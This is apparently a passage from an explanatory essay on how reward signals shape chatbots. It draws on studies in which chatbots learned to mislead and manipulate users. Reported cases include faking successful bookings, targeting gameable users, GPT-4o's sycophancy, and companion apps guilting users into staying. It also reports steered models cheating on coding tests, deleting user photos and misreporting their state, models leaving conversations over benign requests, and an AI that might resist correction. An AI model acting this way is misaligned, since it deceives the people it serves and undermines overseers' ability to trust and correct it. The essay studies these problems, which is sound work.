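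A chatbot's reward may come from ratings such as a thumbs-up, from how long people keep talking, or from another model's estimate of how a user feels. The care robot's reward also depended on its own representation of the old man's pain, whereas a user who is unhappy with a chatbot's answer can give it a thumbs-down whether or not the chatbot registers the unhappiness. Training on reactions could therefore teach a chatbot to flatter or soothe people without helping them, but it gives the chatbot little incentive to stop registering their distress.

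### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from thumbs-up ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama, supplied each user's ratings. Training made the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers users liked, and the team repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

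The chatbot was trained on four kinds of conversation. In the first, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. In the second, users wanted a ticket but did not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful, and in the fourth, they asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, telling customers that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the risks of harmful choices, and agreeing with extreme opinions.

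The false booking shows that a customer's rating and feelings can be poor guides to their welfare. The customer gives a good rating and is probably relieved, but has no ticket. A reward based on the customer's mood at that moment would also have favoured the lie.

In a further experiment on the first kind of conversation, some users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were in the first, "gameable" group, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. In the main version, that information included hints that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

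This resembles Batson's experiments, in which some participants could leave easily and others could not. The chatbot gave good advice to users who would rate it highly only for good advice, and stopped when a user offered an easier way to get a good rating. Someone who saw only its conversations with the other 98% of users could have concluded that it cared about their welfare.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to change the chatbot's behaviour, but improved its scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the lies but taught the chatbot to talk customers out of travelling. Byrnes had feared this kind of result, where penalising an obvious shortcut leads to a subtler one.

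When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by citing the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but the result suggests that a model's expressed concern for a user is poor evidence of what its training strengthened.

All the users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues admit that some of these users were unrealistic, especially those who had a good experience after taking harmful advice. The results show that a model can learn through training to find and target people who reward the wrong behavior, but not how many such people there are.

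### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Emotion-based rewards come closer to a coupled reward because they are meant to measure how the user feels. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort simulated users. Each user was a larger language model given a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the larger model estimated how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward was the final score divided by 100.

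The chatbot's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model. The share of conversations that ended with the user very unhappy fell from 76% to 9%. The chatbot's mathematics score hardly changed (77.8 before and 76.6 after). But the same model simulated the users in both training and the test, so the chatbot may partly have learned what that model responds well to.

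The chatbot also came to use praise and "deep empathy" much more often. Deep empathy includes restating the user's problem and recognizing unspoken intentions. The chatbot still rarely gave advice, but in the best version, the advice it did give came to improve the user's mood. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move "from shallow solutions to genuine empathy", and treat giving advice too readily as the shortcut.

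When a simulated student is about to fail a course, though, the chatbot could raise her emotion score by comforting her without helping her with the course. The score would be the same whether she later saw her tutor or dropped out, because the simulation ends with the conversation. The chatbot was also instructed to improve its friend's mood or make the friendship closer, so it is unsurprising that it gave more comfort than advice.

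Wang and colleagues did not find the chatbot gaming the score, but the only shortcut they ruled out was writing longer replies. Versions trained to reply without first writing out their reasoning tended to settle on generic phrases such as "I'm here for you", yet scored 61.7 and 68.3, which suggests that generic comfort can score fairly well. However, one of these versions received the highest mark for practical suggestions in a separate evaluation, so it had learned more than stock phrases.

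When the researchers trained the model with simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please, the best version's score fell from 79.2 to 66.4, and its practical suggestions got worse. Wang and colleagues think most of these conversations never reached the stage where advice was appropriate. If so, a chatbot rewarded according to users' moods could learn least about giving practical help to the people who are hardest to comfort.

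Later work refines these rewards. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that makes a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the outcome of the conversation. *MICA* (2026) represents a user's emotional needs as a point in space and rewards the chatbot for moving it closer to zero. Moves away from zero reduce the reward, so it doesn't favour upsetting people in order to comfort them, but it could still favour soothing a person whose problem remains.

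*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that what a user needs can change during a conversation, from reassurance to understanding and then to practical guidance. If the reward changed with those needs, a chatbot would get less reward for comforting the user endlessly. No later study seems to have tested whether chatbots trained on emotion scores raise those scores in ways that leave the user worse off. Such a test would need a record of what happened to the user that played no part in the chatbot's reward.

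### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case involving real users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the model's written instructions on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

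The model learned this behaviour in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. But the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison that isolated the effect of the ratings.

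Good results in OpenAI's own checks hid a problem with the update. The automated tests generally went well, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

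A reward coupled to users' feelings might have discouraged part of this behaviour. An agent that lost points whenever a user became angrier would have had a reason not to fuel the anger, whereas a thumbs-up can reward an agent for fuelling it if the user enjoys being agreed with. An agent with the coupled reward would still have had a reason to flatter users if flattery made them feel better.

### Companion apps that make it hard to say goodbye

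Some chatbots use emotional appeals to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot, and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the chatbots' 1,200 replies to the goodbye.

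Chatbots on five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they had yet to share, or claimed to need the user. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never did this.

To test whether the appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with a message the researchers had chosen, and people could then leave or continue.

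| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Demanding an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 41.7 | 0.93 |

The last message appeals to pity, like the sores of Mandeville's beggar. It kept people in the conversation longer than a friendly goodbye did, but it was the least effective of the five appeals, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people said again that they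 wanted to leave.

The experiment shows how such messages affect users, but it doesn't explain why the apps produce them. An app's makers may have trained its chatbot to prolong conversations or told it to be clingy. The chatbot may also be imitating romantic fiction, or playing a character that another user wrote. De Freitas and colleagues point to the makers' intentions, because Flourish behaved differently and most of the other apps earn more when people stay longer. Their explanation is plausible, but one exception among six apps isn't enough to tell whether the messages result from training or design.

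These cases differ in what the behaviour improves:

| Case | What improves | What may not improve | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues' chatbot | Signal (ratings) | Welfare | Training |
| Wang and colleagues' chatbot | Felt state (simulated) | Welfare | Training |
| The GPT-4o update | Signal (ratings) | Felt state and welfare | Mostly training, by OpenAI's account |
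| Companion apps | Signal (time and messages) | Felt state and welfare | Unknown |

Wang and colleagues' chatbot is the closest to an agent with a coupled reward, but it also has the least evidence of harm. The clearest harm comes from rewards for ratings, which people can give for reasons that have little to do with how they feel. The GPT-4o episode therefore supports the narrower claim that training can strengthen whatever improves a measurement even when people end up worse off, but it doesn't show what coupled rewards do.

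### Models that leave the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end a chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), they may do this only when a user asks them to, or as a last resort when a user remains abusive or keeps making harmful requests. A chatbot that ends a distressing conversation seems to be doing what the woman did when she turned the corner to get away from the fallen cyclist, but Anthropic tells these models not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

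Anthropic chose to let the models end conversations, and set rules for when they can, partly in case the models have welfare of their own. The rules do not fully explain the inclination to leave, because in tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what the company calls "apparent distress" with people seeking harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. But these people were asking for things like help with terrorism, so leaving them is closer to refusing to take part in a crime than to abandoning someone in pain.

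Other models sometimes leave people who may be suffering. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models real conversations between people and chatbots and let them leave at any point. They estimate that the models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations, depending on the model and the way it could leave. Some left when a user wrote in capital letters, raised mental health concerns or discussed writer's block. A version of Qwen wrote that it left because it had difficulty handling such an emotional topic.

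That sounds like empathic distress, but the study gives no evidence that it came from a learned aversion to users' suffering. Developers had not deliberately trained the models to leave, and Ensign and colleagues did not measure whether leaving relieved anything. The models also left when users corrected their mistakes, asked them to play a role, or requested a scene about a forgotten tuna sandwich. The requests that made a model leave varied greatly with the method it was given for leaving. A general caution about sensitive or unusual requests could explain much of this behavior.

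Written instructions can produce the same behaviour without any aversion. Ensign and colleagues cite an instruction for Microsoft's Bing chatbot to stop responding and end the conversation when there was confrontation or stress. Someone who saw only the abrupt endings might have thought the chatbot couldn't bear the tension.

When models do produce distressed language, they may be responding to criticism of themselves rather than to the user's suffering. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes conversations in which a model's replies became more distressed as users repeatedly rejected its answers. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral words such as "Continue", the model's frustration did not increase, even when the puzzles were impossible.

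### Emotion representations inside language models

Researchers can look for something like shared distress in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then identified a pattern of activity that distinguished each emotion's stories from the others. They could measure how active a pattern was in a conversation, or strengthen it artificially, which is called steering.

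The model represents the feelings of whoever is speaking and the feelings of the other person in almost unrelated ways. These representations are tied to the roles in a conversation rather than to the user or the chatbot. The model therefore represents a user's sadness while reading the user's message much as it represents the chatbot's sadness while writing a reply. While writing the reply, it represents the user's sadness differently. This is a kind of self-other overlap, but it doesn't mean that the user's sadness becomes the chatbot's.

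Some of the patterns depend more on the user's situation than on the user's mood. When a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller, a pattern for terror was more active if the dose was 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, than if it was 1,000. Like the child who is afraid for Bambi before Bambi notices the danger, the model can represent a threat the person doesn't feel. Such a system has some of the information it would need to put a person's welfare ahead of their mood.

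A model can have the information and still not act on it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a simulated widow who has stopped taking her blood pressure medication and asks the chatbot, a version of Qwen3, not to call for help. The model identified her intention to die but still gave a reply that the researchers judged enabling. In this respect, the model resembles Yoshida and Man's agents that could observe a partner's hunger but had no reward for relieving it.

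Steering experiments suggest that a warmer response can be less helpful. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened a pattern for "loving", Claude flattered people more and agreed with them more readily. Weakening the pattern made Claude blunter. In one example, a user was frightened because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. Normally, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the belief. With the loving pattern strengthened, it called the paintings a gift and suggested painting joy and healing instead. That may briefly soothe the user's fear, but it leaves them believing that they can foresee disasters.

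A pattern for "desperate" had a different effect. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, it cheated to pass the tests about 5% of the time with the pattern suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strengthened. An agent in such a state might be more likely to take shortcuts with people too. But the researchers produced the state by intervening on the model, not by showing it a suffering user, and they do not claim that the model feels anything.

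Training doesn't always push a model towards pleasing people. After the later stages of Claude's training, patterns for enthusiasm became less active, and patterns for gloom and reflection became more active. When a user said they had stopped talking to most people because Claude understood them better, the earlier model replied that it was honoured by their trust, then gently raised a concern. The finished model replied more directly that the isolation worried it.

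In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a representation of pain in all 25 openly available models they examined. It became more active when someone threatened or insulted the model, but not when a user was suffering. Patterns for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. This counts against the idea that these models already register a user's pain as their own. But in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) confirmed the difference only in some early and middle parts of the networks he tested, and found evidence against it in the late parts.

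Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether a model in such a state would try to escape it. They strengthened the pain pattern and let models choose between buttons. The models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's data or their own in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without the change. They did so even when the button offered nothing in return, which suggests they were not seeking relief. The researchers conclude that the pain pattern mainly disrupts the models' usual avoidance of harm.

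Asking the models about the state would not have revealed it. When Ferrara strengthened the pain pattern in a version of Qwen, the model chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in at least 80% of trials. But when he asked it what had changed, it never named pain in 2,880 trials, even though a simple statistical test could detect the state in the network's activity. So when another version of Qwen says it left a conversation because the topic was too emotional, that explanation is weak evidence of why it left.

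## Ways to tie the reward to the person's welfare

A coupled reward increases whenever an agent registers a person as better off, so the agent's designers have to make helping the person the best way to increase it. They could make the reward depend on what the agent believes instead of what it sees, add a reward for being well regarded, or stop rewarding the agent for influencing the person's signals. They could also try to give the agent a goal directly about the person's condition, which would be the closest counterpart of compassion. Researchers have hardly tested these ideas on agents that register others' distress, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

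### Rewarding the agent for what it believes

A reward that depends on what the robot believes about the person's welfare mainly discourages leaving and faking. If the care robot leaves the old man's room, it still believes that his hip is broken, so it keeps losing points.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being offers to give Byrnes's spouse a small bubble tea if Byrnes presses a button that destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens. The aliens live too far away for any news to reach him, and nobody else would ever find out. Byrnes would refuse because he would know what he had done, and thinking about it would feel as bad as stubbing his toe. An AI whose reward depended only on what its trainers could observe would lose no reward by pressing the button.

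Learning could still weaken this reaction, since nothing bad happens to Byrnes when distant strangers suffer. He suggests that the brain avoids this by learning selectively. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and while they are active, the brain adjusts its learned sense of when it is dealing with a person. When nobody is there, that sense still responds to thoughts about people but stops changing. Engineers could copy this by letting the robot revise its judgment of pain only while it is with a patient, so it wouldn't learn from hours in an empty corridor that patients are fine.

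Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, says he had given too much credit to this pause in learning, which on its own leads to things like phobias. Compassion also requires the reward to respond to the right thing, which in his example is the belief that the aliens are happy.

A reward that depends on what the agent believes about a person's welfare also gives the agent a reason to believe the person is well. The robot might interpret the old man's silence as comfort. Designers can guard against this by training the robot's beliefs only for accuracy, as Yoshida and Man did when they taught their agents, without using the reward, to read hunger from a display.

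If its beliefs are accurate on average, the robot also gains nothing by avoiding news. Suppose it thinks the man's pain is equally likely to be 0 or 10, so it counts the pain as 5. If it checks, it will find 0 half the time and 10 the other half, which still averages 5, and it will know whether to fetch help.

This protection disappears if suffering the robot sees counts more than suffering it only believes is happening, or if the man's pain counts only while the robot is thinking about him. People seem to have both weaknesses, which is partly why looking away relieves them.

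A designer could make the reward count the robot's estimate of the man's pain at every moment, even when the robot was attending to something else. But the robot would also have to recognize him as someone whose pain counts. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes worries about an AI that cares too little about people because it doesn't register them as people, or that cares so much about teddy bears that it wastes resources on them.

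Even if the robot recognized everyone and judged their pain accurately, it could still sedate them.

### Rewarding the agent for being well regarded

Byrnes thinks a powerful AI with only a Sympathy Reward would take sedation, as in the example of the sister's drugged coffee, to an extreme. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter that does nothing except feel pleasure.

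Byrnes's examples of secret antidepressants and lobotomies suggest that people feel some of the same pull. But in *Social drives 1* he argues that another drive, which he calls Approval Reward, usually outweighs it.

Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) describes Approval Reward as pleasure when friends and admired people think well of us, and displeasure when they think badly of us. Imagining their reaction brings a weaker version of the same reward. Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that pride develops from it. Someone may therefore behave decently when nobody is watching because she likes how she would look to others.

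Such a reward would discourage the care robot from drugging the old man, because he would be furious if he found out. It would also give the robot a reason to stay with him, much as Byrnes thinks wanting to be seen as compassionate helps keep people with suffering friends.

But the reward may go to displays of care instead of actual care. Byrnes thinks the same drive leads people to flatter, sugar-coat, compete for credit and pretend not to know about problems. He also thinks people avoid disapproval in the same ways they avoid others' suffering, such as by ignoring their critics. A robot could likewise learn to spend its time with patients who thank it and neglect those who complain.

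A large difference in power makes this worse. In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes presents the problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that Byrnes himself often avoids lying because he pictures being caught. A sufficiently capable AI could be certain it wouldn't be caught, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

The optimist replies that people also care what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, without trying to brainwash the cartoon character. Byrnes also worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but he is hardly bothered when someone thinks less of him for disagreeing if he is confident he is right. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that such pride could survive a large imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.

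Those conditions depend on how the pride develops. Suppose designers make an AI want the approval of one sensible person, Hugh. Hugh may sometimes approve of honest answers and sometimes of pleasant falsehoods. Since his approval is the common factor, the AI is likely to learn to please him. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest immediately affects Hugh's reaction. The same probably applies to care, since a patient responds at once to a concerned voice but may not know for weeks whether the treatment worked.

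Byrnes finds another route more promising, in which pride grows out of something a person already likes. A man who loves the taste of wine comes to admire people who know about wine, then takes pride in his own knowledge of it. Byrnes suggests that compassion can develop the same way, as people learn that compassionate companions are good to have around and end up proud of being compassionate themselves. It is unclear whether a machine would follow this route, since a robot that never needs comfort or protection has less reason to value compassionate company.

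Combining the two rewards also requires balancing them. A very strong Sympathy Reward makes the AI pursue bliss regardless of what people want, and a very weak one has no effect. Byrnes infers that some strength in between should work, but doesn't know which. His pessimist adds that an AI that wanted bliss and respected social norms might gradually change the norms until they allowed it. The optimist answers that an AI able to plan ahead would notice what it was doing and could object.

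Unlike sympathy, approval gives the agent a reason to consider what people would accept as well as how they feel. But people can only approve or disapprove of what they know about, so the old man may be grateful to a robot that tells him his hip is healing when it isn't.

### Removing the incentive to influence the signal

Designers could also try to make silencing and flattery useless to the agent. The simplest way is to have someone the agent can't influence judge the person's welfare. For example, a doctor who never meets the care robot could assess the old man's hip from an X-ray, so the robot would earn no reward for threatening the old man or cheering him up.

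*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes an earlier proposal called decoupled approval, in which the agent receives feedback on a different action from the one it took. For example, a rater might watch a robot fetch a nurse for a patient but be asked whether the robot should threaten the patient. The action then has less chance to influence its own rating. Decoupled approval doesn't help if the rater is mistaken about what is good for the patient.

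Asking the person to rate the help later can expose lies and comfort that wears off. The customer with the false booking would give a very different rating at the airport. But a delay also gives an agent time to change what the person cares about before they give the rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that she ends up more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health. Eventually Alice eats badly, feels no guilt and is sincerely pleased with the assistant, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

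Another of their examples quantifies this incentive. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so an AI loses 100 points for showing him the first one. He then becomes a believer, and the AI gains 100 points for each further theory it shows him. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him is worthwhile from the third step, when the total reaches −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it counts only his final verdict, converting him is worthwhile even in a single step, because his original objection no longer counts.

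Making the agent care only about the next step doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait gets clicks immediately, and that an agent that looks further ahead may avoid it because disappointed users lose trust. Someone who soothes a patient with a pleasant falsehood also gets the good reaction first.

#### Giving no credit for effects through the signal

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing what an agent's training gives it credit for, while leaving its surroundings as they are. They call part of a situation "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what it should be like and an agent could do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The training then scores each action as if the action had no effect on the delicate part.

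In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and beyond it is a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they calculate the reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the short path is worth 0 and the agent takes the long one.

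The agent's objective gives it no reason to push the person into the river. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it has no reason to rescue them either. A care robot that treated the old man's feelings the same way wouldn't manipulate them, but it would have no reason to comfort him.

The general definition lets designers choose which causal paths count, so a more selective version could reward help by crediting the robot for reducing the man's groans only when the reduction comes from a change in his hip, and only to that extent. Suppose his groans are at 10 and the robot earns a point for each point they fall, minus the effort it spends.

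| Action | Fall in groans | Effort | Ordinary reward | Reward if only effects through the hip count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Get the hip treated | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Threaten him | 10 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Give him morphine | 8 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The ordinary reward favours threatening him. For the last column, the designers ask how much he would groan if his hip changed as it does under each action but the robot otherwise left him alone. The threat leaves his hip broken, so it earns nothing and loses points for effort. Treatment is now the best choice. If the designers had treated the groans themselves as delicate, the calculation would have held them at 10 throughout, treatment would have scored −6, and doing nothing would have been best.

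One drawback is that the robot gets no credit for relieving the man's pain with morphine, even though he would want it while he waited for his operation. The designers could count that path too, but then sedation would also earn credit. A causal diagram can't settle which ways of making someone feel better are acceptable, so the designers still have to decide.

Designers also need to know how each cause affects the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't measure these separate effects once they extend over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A hospital robot, for example, would have to estimate how a particular man's hip, a drug and a frightening voice each affect his groans.

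Removing the incentive to change something doesn't prevent an agent from changing it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated article recommenders, with simulated users who become more interested in the topics they see. The method slowed the drift in users' interests without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but even random recommendations caused some drift. They also tested an earlier method that moves each system to different users at every step so that it can't benefit from having changed them. This slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because the systems became more accurate.

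#### Whose judgment should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that can change what people want, and find that each either rewards unwelcome influence or makes the AI too cautious. One objective, which is close to Farquhar and colleagues' method, judges the AI by what people would have wanted without it. This objective fails in the case of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Without the AI's influence he would keep longing to be a poet, so the objective rewards the AI for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however miserable he becomes.

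Another objective lets the AI act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This rule would have stopped the sister from drugging her brother's coffee, because he objected beforehand, even though he might be grateful afterwards. It would allow the old man's operation if he wanted it both before and after. But it would also leave a severely depressed man untreated if he refused a treatment he would later be glad of. In several of Carroll and colleagues' examples, including Bob's, the rule permits only inaction.

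More recent work tests whether ordinary training data already contain the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users sometimes give good ratings to conversations that could weaken their control over their own lives, as when they ask the chatbot Claude to make a moral judgment for them and it simply does. The study also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several answers to the same request and scored them with a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between answers. The highest-scoring answer was sometimes disempowering even when another answer was not, though the model didn't favour disempowering answers as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest.

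*Who's in Charge?* proposes training preference models on whether an answer leaves people more able to run their own lives. This would penalize flattery that makes people dependent. But autonomy is only one part of welfare. A man with a broken hip, for example, may need someone else to take charge for an afternoon.

### Giving the agent a goal about the other person

The example of the frantic mother suggests that compassion differs from empathic distress in the person's aim. If so, a machine wouldn't need warm feelings to have a counterpart of compassion. It would need to represent the old man's condition separately from his groans and from its own reward, and to choose actions by their predicted effect on that condition. It would rate turning off its microphone as useless, because his hip would still be broken.

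A robot with such a goal could act to protect it, much as a person who doesn't want to become an addict refuses an addictive drug. If it wanted the old man to recover, it would have a similar reason not to train itself to stop paying attention to him. But a robot that had mistakenly come to want him quiet would also have a reason to resist correction.

The goal also requires the agent to distinguish itself from the other person. *Social drives 1* warns that sympathetic people can want others to have what they themselves would like. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs him to watch a video game and beams when he does, though Byrnes keeps saying he doesn't care about it. An agent that couldn't tell the old man's wishes from its own might offer him something only it wants, such as a full battery. This is a reason to doubt that greater self-other overlap would be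 enough, even if it made an agent care more.

Byrnes has considered installing the goal directly. Engineers would look inside a trained AI for its concept of something like "human flourishing", make that concept strongly desirable to it, and prevent later learning from weakening the desire. He has become more pessimistic about this plan because concepts change as an AI learns. A person decides whether an unfamiliar case counts as flourishing by consulting their own feelings about it. An AI without comparable feelings would have only its current associations with the word, and might extend them in ways people would find absurd.

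A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* disagrees, pointing out that Claude can already reason in detail about fairly unusual moral cases, using intuitions from human writing and later training. Byrnes answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that seem strange may still be familiar to a language model. They disagree about what such a model would do in a world that nobody has written about.

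A more basic objection is that an agent can learn what it means for someone to fare better only from signals such as faces, words, ratings and medical tests. As with the robot trained in a closed room, this evidence may fit "he looks well" as closely as "he is well". "He looks well" may even be easier to learn, just as Byrnes expects an AI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest.

It helps to train the agent on more varied evidence, which could include patients who smile despite a fracture and patients who cry while recovering, with later examinations to show each patient's actual condition. An agent that judged by appearances would then do badly. But it might still confuse recovery with a good examination result, and better evidence of that difference would have to come from another test.

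Byrnes describes a dilemma about how long such training should continue. If the agent keeps adjusting its goal to new labels, it will eventually face situations where the labels no longer match what its designers meant, perhaps because of a new technology. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing, and the old lessons will lose their meaning. He finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continuing, since people also keep adjusting their values throughout life.

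The objection doesn't show that compassion is impossible to learn, because people also learn about others' welfare from faces and cries, and many parents would still refuse the pill that calmed them and left their child untreated. But people start with inborn social drives, and even a short course of compassion training builds on concern they already have. Byrnes doesn't yet know how to write those drives into a machine. He tentatively favours letting an AI watch many videos of people, then finding the concepts of emotion it has formed and labelling them by hand. The person labelling the concept of suffering would still have to judge from the videos who was suffering.
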